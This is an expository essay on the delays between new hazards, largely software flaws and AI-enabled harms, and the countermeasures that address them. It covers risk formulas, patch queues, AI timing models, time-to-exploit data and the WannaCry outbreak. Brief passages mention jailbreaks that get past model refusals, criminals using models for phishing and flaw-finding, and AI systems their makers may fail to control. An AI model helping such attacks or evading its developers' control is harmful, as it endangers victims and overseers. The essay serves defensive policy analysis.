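# Lags between new AI hazards and deployed countermeasures

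## Stages between a new hazard and a working defence

New technologies often make new kinds of harm possible before anyone has a defence ready. Road deaths rose with the number of motor vehicles for much of the twentieth century. They began to fall around 1970, even though the number of vehicles kept growing, as seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving took effect. Jamie Bernardi uses this history as a precedent in the essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*. A *hazard* here is a new way to do harm, such as a flaw in a widely used program or a tool that lets anyone make a convincing fake video. A *countermeasure* is anything that removes the hazard or reduces its harm, such as a software fix, a vaccine or a law. The *lag* runs from the day the hazard becomes usable to the day a countermeasure is working where people need it.

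When defences arrive after the hazards they address, harm accumulates in the interval. A common worry is that AI may lengthen this interval by producing hazards faster than institutions respond. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that enough incidents well short of a national catastrophe could together outweigh AI's benefits. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, warn that AI may create problems faster than society can put solutions in place, and that some damage may be permanent even if the delay is short. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

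Legislation is about the slowest countermeasure, though, and that comparison therefore makes the gap look as wide as possible. Software makers often fix a flaw within days or weeks. AI also helps defenders. Bengio and colleagues mention Big Sleep, a Google AI agent that helps researchers search for software flaws and that reportedly foiled an attempted attack in 2025. They treat the balance between attack and defence as an open question. Whether AI lengthens lags overall depends on which part of the lag it affects and by how much.

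### Discovery, development and deployment

The lag between a new hazard and a working defence has three parts: the *discovery lag*, until defenders learn of the hazard; the *development lag*, until they have made a countermeasure; and the *deployment lag*, until the countermeasure is in use wherever the hazard reaches. Security engineers use much the same division. *Cyber Autonomy* (2020) splits the handling of a software flaw into the time from discovery to announcement, the time to write a patch, and the time to install the patch on the machines in use. A *patch*, which is a change to a program that removes a flaw, protects only those who have installed it.

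In an invented example, volunteers maintain a free program that resizes photographs, and 1,000 online shops use it. On 1 March 2023 the volunteers release a version with a mistake that could let a stranger take over a shop's server. Nobody notices the mistake until 10 January 2026, when a criminal gang finds it and writes a working exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to carry out an attack. On 20 January the gang breaks into its first shop. On 9 February a security researcher investigating the break-in finds the mistake and writes to the volunteers. They release a patch and announce the flaw on 23 February. Half the shops have installed the patch by 9 March, and the last one installs it on 24 May.

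The hazard became usable on 10 January, so the discovery lag was 30 days. The development lag was 14 days and the deployment lag 90, for a total of 134. Faster programming could have saved two weeks at most. The longest delay came from shopkeepers who had not applied a free patch that was already available. A shop that patched on the first day was open to attack for 44 days, and the slowest shop for all 134. Any single figure for a deployment lag therefore depends on the choice of how many exposed users must be protected before the countermeasure counts as deployed.

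GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, estimated in *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) that a flaw typically went undetected for 218 weeks. Developers then took 4.4 weeks to release a fix, an alert about it went out 10 weeks later, and projects that applied the fix took one week to do so. The time before detection makes up more than nine-tenths of the total. GitHub's method probably overstates the 218 weeks, because it counts every old version that might have contained the flaw, and the one week describes only the fastest quarter of active projects. The ten weeks before the alert deserve more attention than they usually get, because a fix existed but the people who needed it had not heard of it, and better programming would not remove that delay in deployment.

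The cumulative risk during a lag depends on the rate of attacks as well as the number of days, and that rate can rise once a flaw is public. When the volunteers announced their flaw on 23 February, every other criminal could learn of it too. Earlier research reviewed in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) found that attacks become more frequent for a while after a flaw is disclosed, and also after its patch comes out. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites a 2012 study of 18 flaws that attackers had exploited in secret for 312 days on average. After the flaws became public, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

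People who find flaws usually handle this danger through *coordinated disclosure*: they tell the software maker privately and keep the flaw secret until a fix is ready, a period called the *embargo*. The AI company Anthropic did this in April 2026 with flaws that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). It reported flaws to the people who maintain the software, and for many that were still unfixed it published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that can later prove what the company knew without revealing the details. If the researcher in the example had found the mistake before the gang did and kept it secret, the shops would have suffered no harm during the discovery and development stages. Criminals would have had to wait for the patch and study it, so the whole lag would have been a deployment lag.

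### Where the count begins

In the example the flaw existed from 1 March 2023, someone could use it from 10 January 2026, and someone did use it from 20 January. A researcher could reasonably date the hazard from any of these. Some published figures start from another event altogether, the announcement or the patch. The same flaw then yields very different numbers:

| Measure | Counted from | Counted to | Days |
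|---|---|---|---|
| Lifespan of the flaw | release of the faulty version | release of the patch | 1,090 |
| Lag | working exploit | last shop protected | 134 |
| Time under attack | first attack | last shop protected | 124 |
| Time-to-exploit | release of the patch | first attack | −34 |

Lags are longest when measured from the moment a flaw comes into existence. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) reports average lifespans ranging from 847 days for flaws in packages written in the programming language Rust to 1,473 days for those in Ruby packages. Among the flaws that Anthropic described in April 2026, one had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Attackers can't use a flaw that nobody knows about, though some researchers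 treat all of this time as dangerous. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of encryption software, counts a flaw as exploitable from release until the user installs the patch. Long lifespans are better evidence of a stock of dormant flaws that a sufficiently good searcher could make usable within a short time. This is one way AI could produce many hazards at once without introducing new flaws.

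The date when a hazard becomes usable matters most for measuring a lag, but it is the hardest to observe because attackers with a working exploit have good reason to keep it secret. Ablon, of the research organisation RAND, had access to a rare collection of undisclosed flaws and put the average time from private discovery to public disclosure at 6.9 years. Other people found only about 5.7% of the flaws each year. Most researchers have no such collection, so they use the date when exploit code became public. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* treats public exploit code as a measure of the supply of attack technology and recorded attacks as a measure of its use. The two are only loosely linked, because many flaws with public exploit code are never used in an attack and many attacks rely on unpublished code.

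When Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, first measured these lags, one of their data feeds had recorded publications of exploit code as attacks. These made up 40% of all the attack dates. Correcting the error reduced the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" from 458 to 86. The median wait for a patch, among flaws patched after exploitation, fell from 39.5 days to 10.6. Even the corrected dates of first use are mostly late, because 2,401 of the 3,756 are the day a public catalogue listed the flaw, and attacks may have begun long before.

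*Time-to-exploit* figures need similar care. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, counts the days from the release of a patch to the first known attack, so the result is negative when the attack came first. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, gives Mandiant's latest mean as an estimated −7 days. The Zero Day Clock, a public dataset, counts from disclosure instead and cannot go below zero. It draws on collections of exploit code as well as records of attacks. Its median, which *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reproduces, fell from 771 days in 2018 to 0 in 2025 and 2026. For the photograph program, Mandiant's method would give −34 days and the Zero Day Clock's would give 0. Both series measure how soon attackers move, not how long the shops take to patch.

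Sources also define *zero-day* differently. Suppose a software maker announces a flaw on Monday, an attacker exploits it on Wednesday, and a patch comes out on Friday. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated repair, counts a flaw as a zero-day until a patch is out, so Wednesday's attack exploits a zero-day. The attack would not qualify under *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, which requires the attack to come no later than the flaw's publication, or under the glossary of Bengio and colleagues, which reserves the term for flaws unknown to the provider. The patch is the better dividing line for studying lags, because a business attacked on Wednesday had no patch to install even if it knew about the flaw. By that standard, a zero-day is a flaw that someone attacks before a patch exists.

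### Changing the model or changing its surroundings

If the gang had used an AI model to find the mistake, the patch would not have changed what the model could do. Making the model refuse such requests, or keeping it out of the gang's hands, would have been another way to protect the shops. Bernardi and colleagues build their framework on this difference. *Capability-modifying* interventions affect which AI capabilities developers create and who can access them. *Adaptation* takes the capabilities and their spread as given, and changes other parts of society to reduce the resulting harm. They compare the two approaches to climate policy, where governments cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

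A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter that immediately applies to every user's request, so the deployment lag can be close to zero. Such protection is imperfect, however. People have found *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse, even for models that run only on the developer's servers. *Open-weight models* are harder to protect because anyone can download their parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and the developer cannot later change or recall the copies. Bernardi and colleagues add that dangerous models will get cheaper to build. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. They also object that restrictions affect legitimate users, since a model that will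 not discuss virology is less useful to medical students as well as to bioterrorists.

Adaptation starts from a causal chain with five links: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Bernardi and colleagues illustrate it with spear phishing, which means sending deceptive messages tailored to a particular person. A developer builds a general-purpose model, and it becomes widely available. A criminal uses it to write such messages automatically and sends them to a company's staff. An employee falls for one, and the criminal gets into confidential files, which is the initial harm. If the company makes weapons, the criminal might sell the files to a foreign state that copies a weapon or learns its weak points, and people may die as a result.

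*Avoidance* makes the harmful use harder or less worthwhile. The company can make its employees' names and contact details difficult to find, and the state can threaten phishers with punishment. *Defence* lowers the chance that the messages work if they still arrive. The company can train its staff, install software that flags suspicious emails, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, each with a colleague's approval. *Remedy* limits the harm after the criminal gets in. The company might keep false and misleading documents on its servers, and governments might give employees with unwritten know-how reasons not to work for the foreign state. In *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, the criminals want money, and the remedy is insurance or compensation for the victims.

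Companies and individuals have to prepare remedies in advance, even though remedies act late in the chain. False documents help only if the company plants them before the theft, and insurance pays only those who bought it beforehand. Each kind of adaptation has its own lag, and most depend on far more people than a change to a model does, because every company has to train its own staff. Against a hazard from an open-weight model, there may be no alternative to adaptation.

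Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle in which society identifies a risk, works out possible responses, then implements them and measures the results. These steps closely match discovery, development and deployment. They expect much of the trouble to come in the last step, and point out that measures against smoking took decades after its dangers were widely known. They also recommend that developers release powerful models in stages, which lengthens what other writers call the adaptation buffer, the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability.

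Little is known about how well these measures work against AI hazards. Bernardi and colleagues offer their examples as aids to brainstorming and make no claim about the merits of particular measures. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues still found little concrete evidence that most such measures are effective in an AI context. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) addresses the prior question of how to measure, before a shock arrives, a society's capacity to cope and adapt.

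## How delay adds up to risk

A hazard usually does more damage the longer it goes without a countermeasure. The simplest model of this combines the length of the lag with the *attack rate*, which is the chance per unit of time that a hazard causes harm while no countermeasure is in place.

Suppose a hospital's booking system has a flaw with an attack rate of 2% a month, and the lag is six months. Divide the six months into n short intervals. If they are short enough, the chance of harm in each is just the attack rate times the interval's length, or 0.12/n, so the hospital comes through one interval unharmed with probability 1 − 0.12/n. If the intervals are independent, it comes through all of them with probability (1 − 0.12/n)^n. As n grows, this approaches exp(−0.12), where exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. In general:

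chance of at least one harm = 1 − exp(−attack rate × lag)

For the hospital, the answer is about 11%. Ten independent hazards of the same kind have a combined exponent of 1.2, and the chance that at least one of them causes harm is about 70%. Halving every lag halves the expected number of harms, from 1.2 to 0.6, but it lowers the chance of at least one by only about a third, to about 45%, because some of the harms avoided would have been the second or third. The expected number is the better measure if incidents are damaging but bearable, while the chance of at least one matters more if a single incident would be ruinous.

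Because the attack rate is multiplied by the lag, halving the rate does as much good as halving the lag. A hospital that can't get a patch any sooner can still reduce the attack rate by taking its booking system off the public internet while it waits.

### Attack rates that change

Real attack rates are rarely constant. The formula still works if a sum of each month's attack rate replaces the product, but it then matters which part of the lag a defender cuts. Suppose the hospital's attack rate is 0.5% a month for five months and jumps to 9.5% in the sixth, when someone publishes a tool that automates the attack. The total is still 12% and the risk is still 11%. Ending the lag a month early would cut the risk to 2.5%, compared with 9.5% if the attack rate were constant.

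Some of the earliest evidence shows a jump of this kind. In *Windows of Vulnerability*, Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000) studied break-ins that sites reported between 1996 and 1999 to the CERT Coordination Center, a security team at Carnegie Mellon University. They picked the three flaws with the most incidents, including one in phf, a program that let visitors to a website search a staff directory. Jennifer Myers discovered the phf flaw and posted the details on 5 February 1996, and advisories explaining how to correct it followed within weeks. The first known script, a ready-made attack program, appeared in June. Break-ins did not rise much until August, and they continued until November 1998.

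The other two flaws were in IMAP mail servers and in BIND, which translates internet names into numerical addresses. Patches for these were also available at least a month before sites reported break-ins. Attackers exploited BIND for about six months, compared with a year or more for the other flaws, a difference Arbaugh and colleagues attributed to closer management of machines that the internet depends on. They concluded that automation, more than disclosure, triggers widespread attacks, although they conceded that a script can only come after some kind of disclosure. Existing patches could have prevented almost all the reported break-ins.

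Browne, Arbaugh and colleagues (2000), in *A Trend Analysis of Exploitations*, found that a single formula, with different constants, described the cumulative count of incidents for each of three flaws. The three were chosen because they were popular with attackers, so they can't represent flaws in general. Many victims also never report a break-in, and reports tail off when attackers and administrators lose interest in an old flaw.

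### Waiting for users to install the fix

The hospital example has only one system, so the danger ends on one date. A popular program runs on thousands of machines, and each has its own date. The security writer Bruce Schneier called the period of danger the "window of exposure". In the passage reproduced in Linux Today's *Closing the Window of Exposure*, he says it lasts until the patch is installed.

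Suppose a group of machines has a flaw, a fix appears after 30 days, and half of the machines still without the fix install it in each 30-day period after that. Every machine is exposed for the first 30 days. The fraction still exposed t days after the fix appears is (1/2)^(t/30). Integrating that fraction over time gives an average of 30/ln 2, or about 43, more days of exposure per machine. Mean exposure is therefore about 73 days, and nearly 60% of it comes after the fix is available.

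The typical machine has the fix by day 60, but a few very slow owners make the mean longer. About 400 days after the fix comes out, one of the 10,000 machines is still vulnerable. At an attack rate of 2% a month for each machine, attackers would break into roughly 470 machines over the whole period.

Writing the fix in 15 days instead of 30 would lower mean exposure to 58 days. Getting owners to install it twice as fast would lower it to about 52. Both figures assume that everyone eventually installs the fix, but Arbaugh and colleagues point out that some organisations never do. If the owners of just 5% of the machines never install the fix and scrap the machines three years after the flaw became usable, mean exposure rises to about 124 days, and those machines account for more than 40% of the total. Replacing them or disconnecting them from the network would reduce this exposure, but writing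 the fix faster would not.

### Limited capacity to fix

The discussion so far has assumed that each hazard's lag doesn't depend on other hazards. In practice the same people fix many flaws, so a flaw has to wait while they work on others. The simplest model is a queue with one team that takes flaws in the order they arrive. Flaws arrive at random times, and the work each one needs varies at random. If the team can fix 10 flaws a month on average, the mean time from a flaw's arrival to its fix is 1/(10 − arrivals per month) months.

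When 8 flaws arrive a month, that is half a month. When 9.5 arrive, it is two months. An increase of less than a fifth in the number of flaws has quadrupled the lag, even though the team works no slower. The number of flaws open at any moment rises even more, because there are more flaws and each stays open longer. With an attack rate of 2% a month per open flaw, the long-run results are:

| Flaws arriving per month | Mean time to a fix | Flaws open on average | Expected harms per year |
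|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 months | 4 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 1 month | 9 | 2.2 |
| 9.5 | 2 months | 19 | 4.6 |
| 9.9 | 10 months | 99 | 23.8 |

If more than 10 flaws arrive each month, the backlog keeps growing, so there is no long-run average. At 12 a month, the team falls behind by two flaws every month, and about 24 are waiting after a year.

The delays come from chance. A team with enough capacity on average still has idle days that it can't save up for busy ones, and the closer it is to full capacity, the longer it takes to recover from a bad week. A little spare capacity can therefore shorten delays a lot. If 9.5 flaws arrive a month and the team becomes able to fix 12, the mean lag drops from two months to 0.4. A sensible team also fixes the most dangerous flaws first, so the worst ones may not wait long even when the average wait is long. Real teams can run short of capacity. For example,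 many of the flaws that Anthropic's model had found by April 2026 were still unfixed when the company announced the project.

Faster discovery of hazards does not always increase the total risk. Suppose the world will face a fixed list of ten hazards, each open for six months with a 2% chance of causing harm each month. The chance of at least one harm is about 70% whether the hazards arrive one a year for a decade or all at once, though in the second case all the risk falls within six months.

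Now suppose the list has 120 flaws and goes to a team that can fix only 10 a month. If the flaws arrive at 8 a month, each is open for about half a month, so total exposure is at most about 60 months, with 1.2 expected harms. If they all arrive on one day, the last waits a year and the average wait is about six months. Total exposure is then some 726 months, with 14.5 expected harms. The same flaws carry twelve times the risk because they stay open longer. If the tool that found them also enabled the team to fix 120 a month, total exposure would fall back to about 60 months. So how much risk AI adds by producing hazards faster depends on how much it also speeds up fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

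### Where a shorter lag does not help

A lag does no harm if nobody wants to attack. Many flaws stay open for years without harm because the program is obscure or breaking it isn't profitable. Counting open hazards, or adding up their lags, therefore overstates the danger unless each hazard is weighted by its attack rate.

A faster patch can also come too late to reduce the harm. If a gang secretly finds a flaw, breaks into every exposed server over one weekend and copies the files, a patch after 30 days instead of 60 does not get the files back. Mandiant's mean time-to-exploit of −7 days indicates that many attacks now begin before the patch, but a faster patch would be useless only if they also ended before it. The break-ins that Arbaugh and colleagues counted continued for months or years after the patch.

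Releasing a patch can also raise the attack rate, since anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Suppose the attack rate is 0.1% a month while the flaw is obscure and 5% a month once the patch is out. If half the remaining machines install the patch every 30 days, the average machine has about a 7% chance of being attacked after the release. At the earlier rate, it would take about six years to reach the same risk. If nobody else was likely to find the flaw in that time, a quick release followed by slow installation does more harm than waiting. This is a reason to make installation fast before publishing the fix, though it is a weaker one when others are searching for the same flaw.

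The 70% figure for ten hazards holds only if they are independent. Suppose instead that all ten are in one company's software, and that the same gang will exploit either all of them or none. The chance of any harm is then only 11%, but if harm occurs, all ten harms occur at once. The expected number of harms is the same in both cases, but a defender with reserves for only one incident at a time would much prefer the independent hazards.

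Responding faster can also help more when hazards are linked. Some attacks need two flaws open at the same time, one to get into a machine and another to take control of it. If each flaw is independently open 10% of the time, both are open 1% of the time. Halving both lags cuts this to 0.25%, so the attacker's opportunity shrinks by three-quarters rather than half.

Catastrophes that allow no second attempt are the hardest case. With ordinary hazards, defenders often learn of the danger from the first victims, and a long lag after that is harmful but survivable. If the first harm is a pandemic that kills most people, a countermeasure developed in response comes too late to save them. Defenders need to act before the first harm, perhaps after a warning from an experiment. No one can estimate the attack rate from past events, because there are none. The formula still applies with a rate from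 another source, and even a small rate produces a large risk over a long enough time. At 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe passes one half after about 693 years.

### State risk and step risk

Whether to hurry through a dangerous period depends on where the danger comes from. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the terms for this distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A *state risk* comes from being in a situation and adds up for as long as the situation lasts. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A *step risk*, or transition risk, comes from moving into a new situation, and its size generally does not depend on how long the move takes. An unpatched flaw is a state risk, while switching on an AI system that its makers may not be able to control is mostly a step risk. AI is perhaps the clearest example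 of a step risk, according to the forum's entry.

State risks are a reason to move quickly, while a step risk is a reason to wait only if waiting would make the step safer. Suppose humanity faces a 1% chance of catastrophe a year from other causes, which a certain technology would end. Introducing the technology carries a 20% risk today, and safety research reduces that risk by a twentieth each year. Waiting a year lowers the chance of survival by 1% but raises the chance of introducing the technology safely from 80% to 81%, a proportional gain of 1.25%, so waiting is worthwhile. The gain shrinks as the remaining risk does, and the best time to introduce the technology is after about four years. Overall survival is then 80.4% instead of 80%, so getting the timing right makes very little difference. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) credits a 2021 model by Binder with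 the general rule, which is to wait until safety improves no faster, in proportional terms, than the background danger accumulates.

Bostrom compares superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to heart surgery for a patient who will die without it. The surgery could kill the patient immediately, but each day of delay adds to the chance of dying from the disease first. In most of his calculations, the best delay is less than ten years. Launching early is best when safety progress is very fast, because a short wait is enough, and also when it is very slow, because waiting does little to reduce the risk. The best delay is longest when progress is between these extremes, except where the risk is extreme and does not fall, in which case the best policy is never to launch.

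Those results depend heavily on whose survival counts. Bostrom considers only people now alive, so the background danger includes ordinary death from ageing and disease. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and could live about 1,400 with superintelligence, so a gamble lengthens expected life as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 97%. Someone concerned with humanity's long-run survival would count only dangers to humanity as a whole, which are far smaller per year. The forum post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* takes an approach closer to this and finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Its author worries that selfish actors who value their own survival would accept much higher risks. According to the reading-group post *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom's 2014 book judged the state risks of waiting to be low compared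 with the step risk of AI, so he thought fast progress in computer hardware undesirable.

### Whether faster progress lowers total risk

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economics paper, makes the fullest case for faster technological progress. It applies the survival formula to civilisation as a whole. The harm is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. In the basic model, the danger per year depends only on the level of technology. Civilisation passes through each level once, and faster progress means less time at each. If a dangerous stage carries a risk of 0.2% a year and lasts 50 years, the chance of catastrophe is 9.5%. Doubling the speed of progress shortens the stage to 25 years and lowers the chance to 4.9%.

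This works only if the danger eventually falls towards zero, and quickly enough for its total over time to be finite. Otherwise catastrophe is certain on the present path. A temporary burst of progress doesn't change that, though it may bring the catastrophe sooner, which matters to the people alive at the time. A permanent acceleration can make survival possible if the danger was already falling towards zero, but too slowly. Stopping progress doesn't prevent catastrophe in this model either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly danger might be lower, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and enough repetitions would presumably end in disaster.

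In the paper's model, growing wealth can eventually reduce the danger. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a well-run society gives up more consumption for safety. Risk first rises and then falls, a pattern the paper calls an "existential risk Kuznets curve" after a similar curve that economists have proposed for pollution. Long-run survival is possible only if the value of extra consumption declines steeply enough. With a present danger of 0.1% a year and standard economic values for most other parameters, the model gives a 65% chance of long-run survival. A sudden ten-year leap in technology adds about 0.7 percentage points, which would hardly settle an argument about a technology with a step risk of several percent.

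The paper makes two qualifications that bear on lags. Its result applies to a balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects risk speeds up together, and it also works through a case where this doesn't happen. In that case, the danger at time t is A × x, where A is technology and x falls as safety tools improve. A grows as (1 + t)^k, while x is 1/(1 + t)² whatever happens to technology. If k is 0.5, the total risk over time adds up to 2 and the chance of survival is exp(−2), or about 14%. If k is 1.5, the total is infinite and survival is impossible, because technology speeds up while its countermeasures stay on the same schedule and arrive too late. Clinical trials and legislation are tied to such schedules more than software is.

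The other qualification concerns step risk, the danger that comes from developing new technologies. The danger per year depends on the speed of progress raised to some power. If the power is 1, doubling the speed doubles the danger per year and halves the number of years, so the total is unchanged, as with the fixed list of hazards. If the power is 1.5, doubling the speed raises the total by about 41%, and if it is 0.5, the total falls by about 29%. A power above 1 fairly describes experiments that come too fast for anyone to check properly, much as flaws overwhelm a team near its capacity. When Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a government that responds well, faster progress lowers step risk under a wider range of conditions, but partly because they assume that one safety effort can cover many experiments at once. That assumption is reasonable for monitoring sewage for new diseases, but not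 for protective equipment that every laboratory must buy.

In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". They add, in a passage that the business commentary site 2PM quotes in *Strategy* (2026), that if danger rises more than in proportion to the rate of experiments, faster growth increases step risk, and the safest rate may then be finite. It stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. This means that permanent stagnation is not the safest option, but the present growth rate could still be above the safest one. 2PM therefore goes too far in taking the paper to show that slowing down usually makes civilisation less safe.

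The argument from wealth also holds only if governments spend sensibly on safety. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter on Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft objected that fear of conquest can drive states to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. That seems right, and it is a serious problem for applying the model to a technology that states compete over. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result. They also say the result is no argument against regulating risky technologies, since one benefit of growth in their model is that it brings strict regulation sooner.

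Other models reach different answers because they make different assumptions about what speeds up. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), faster growth raises the yearly chance of extinction in a world run by AI where nobody reduces the risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats speeding up science by a year as adding a year to a dangerous period, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner would subtract one. Under the paper's assumption, faster science lowers overall extinction risk only if it also cuts the annual risk by about 2% of its level. McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce total risk if the danger from AI is large compared with all other existential dangers combined, and to increase it if the danger is small. The case for slowing AI development depends on that comparison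 and on whether people use the extra time to make the transition to superintelligence safer.

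## How quickly software flaws are attacked and patched

Software security has the longest measured record of how fast attackers and defenders respond to the same hazard. Mandiant's figures for mean time-to-exploit, the number of days from a patch's release to the first known attack, go back to 2018. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant* reports a mean of 63 days in 2018–19, 32 in 2021–22 and 5 in 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports a mean of −1 in 2024, and Kutscher gives an estimate of −7 for 2025.

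The last figure is a mean over attacked flaws only, which are a tiny minority of all flaws, and it counts zero-days as negative numbers. It therefore doesn't show that attackers now reach every flaw a week before its patch. For example, if attackers use seven of ten flaws 15 days before the patch and the other three 10, 10 and 15 days after it, the mean is −7 days, even though a quick owner could have patched those three before anyone attacked.

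### What the falling mean measures

Zero-days were already the majority when the mean time to first attack was 63 days. In *Think Fast*, Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan (2020) studied 60 flaws from 2018 and 2019. The first known attack came after the patch for only 42% of the flaws, including 12% attacked within a week of the patch and another 15% within a month. A few very late attacks probably kept the mean high. Two of the flaws that attackers first used in 2019 had identifiers dating from 2010 and 2012, and a single wait of eight years, averaged over 60 flaws, adds nearly 50 days to the mean.

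Mandiant's *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) covers 138 flaws disclosed during 2023. It came out in October 2024, so it could not include waits of two years or more between disclosure and attack. Some of the drop in time-to-exploit from 63 days to 5 may therefore come from the choice of flaws. Zero-days also made up a larger share of the 2023 set, at 97 of the 138. The yearly number of zero-days has not grown much since. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

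Other measures point to faster attacks. The security company Flashpoint counts from disclosure rather than from the patch, and its average time to attack fell every year, from 745 days in 2020 to 44 in 2025, according to Black Hat MEA's *From 745 days to 44*. This fall may also be exaggerated, because late attacks on recent flaws may not have happened yet. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) found that the median time from a serious flaw's publication to its listing in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, fell from 8.5 days to 5 in a year. It seems well established that attackers have become faster, but how much faster is uncertain.

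Time-to-exploit also measures only the time to the first attack, and much of the harm can come later. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server software before the company patched it in July 2025, and three more did so afterwards, Help Net Security reports. An organisation that installed the patch at once was protected from the later groups, but it still had to check whether an earlier one had broken in. In September 2026 Mandiant's Charles Carmakal warned users of Citrix's NetScaler network devices to make the same check, because a patch does not necessarily remove an intruder.

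### WannaCry

The WannaCry outbreak of 2017 began about two months after a patch was available. The US National Security Agency had found a flaw in Windows network file sharing and built an exploit for it called EternalBlue. On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for the versions of Windows it still supported. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. On 12 May, attackers released WannaCry, which used EternalBlue to spread between machines, encrypted files and demanded payment.

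Within days, the WannaCry ransomware had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's trusts, which run hospitals and other services. In March and again in April, the health service's IT body had told the trusts to install the patch.

Owners of supported machines had 59 days to install the patch, and the exploit was public for the last 28 of them. Writing the patch a week sooner would have made little difference. Microsoft had stopped supporting Windows XP and released a public patch for it only after the outbreak began, but most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which had had a patch since March.

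Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, stopped most of the spread on the first day by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran. Many computer owners still did not install Microsoft's patch. On 27 June, 105 days after its release, another destructive program, NotPetya, spread partly through the same flaw.

WannaCry also shows that time-to-exploit can be a poor measure of danger. Former officials told the *Washington Post* that the NSA had used EternalBlue for years. If those uses count as attacks, the flaw has a strongly negative time-to-exploit, even though the mass harm came after the patch was released and installing it promptly would have prevented most of it.

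### How long owners take to patch

Recent data suggest that owners are patching flaws more slowly. Verizon's annual study of data breaches covers flaws in CISA's catalogue, which lists those that attackers are known to use. The median time to patch one fully rose from 32 days to 43, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), and the share that organisations had fully fixed fell from 38% to 26%. Blizine (2026) reports that organisations had partly fixed another 58% and had not touched the remaining 16%.

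The 26% figure makes the number of unpatched machines look larger than it is, because one forgotten server keeps a flaw out of the "fully fixed" group. The median understates exposure, because it would still be 43 days if the slowest cases took five years. The earlier calculation of mean exposure showed that those slow cases can account for much of the danger.

An owner who took 43 days to patch would have been protected from WannaCry 16 days before it struck, but would have been much too slow for some recent attacks. In February 2026 one group exploited a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups had done so by the seventh day. Tech Jacks Solutions, summarising a study by the security company Qualys, reports that 63% of critical flaws in CISA's catalogue were still open seven days after disclosure.

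Organisations are patching more than before but fixing a smaller share of their software flaws. Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records, and *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes defenders as working harder than ever and still falling behind. Organisations fixed 63.7 million instances of flaws in 2025, about 30% more than a year earlier, according to Security Point Break (2026). An instance is one flaw on one system, so the same flaw on a thousand machines counts a thousand times. The number of instances rose from 296 million to 527 million over the same year. That works out at about 12 fixes for every 100 instances, down from about 17.

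Some of the increase may come from scanning more machines, which finds flaws that were already there. Even so, the pattern closely resembles the queue described earlier, in which a team can fix more flaws each month while each flaw waits longer. Many organisations already had more work than they could finish before July 2026, when Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in one monthly release.

The order in which a patch and exploit code come out matters, as well as how quickly owners install the patch. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction* compares patching with detected attacks over the months after a patch, using data from several hundred organisations. Defenders appear to gain on attackers when exploit code comes out after the patch, and to fall behind when it comes out before. Timing may not explain the whole difference, because flaws whose exploit code appears early may also be easier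 to attack or differ in other ways. But Metrick and colleagues list nine flaws for which possible attacks began within two days of exploit code or a demonstration being published, which gives some support for keeping such code and demonstrations private until a patch is out.

### Fixes that never reach a release

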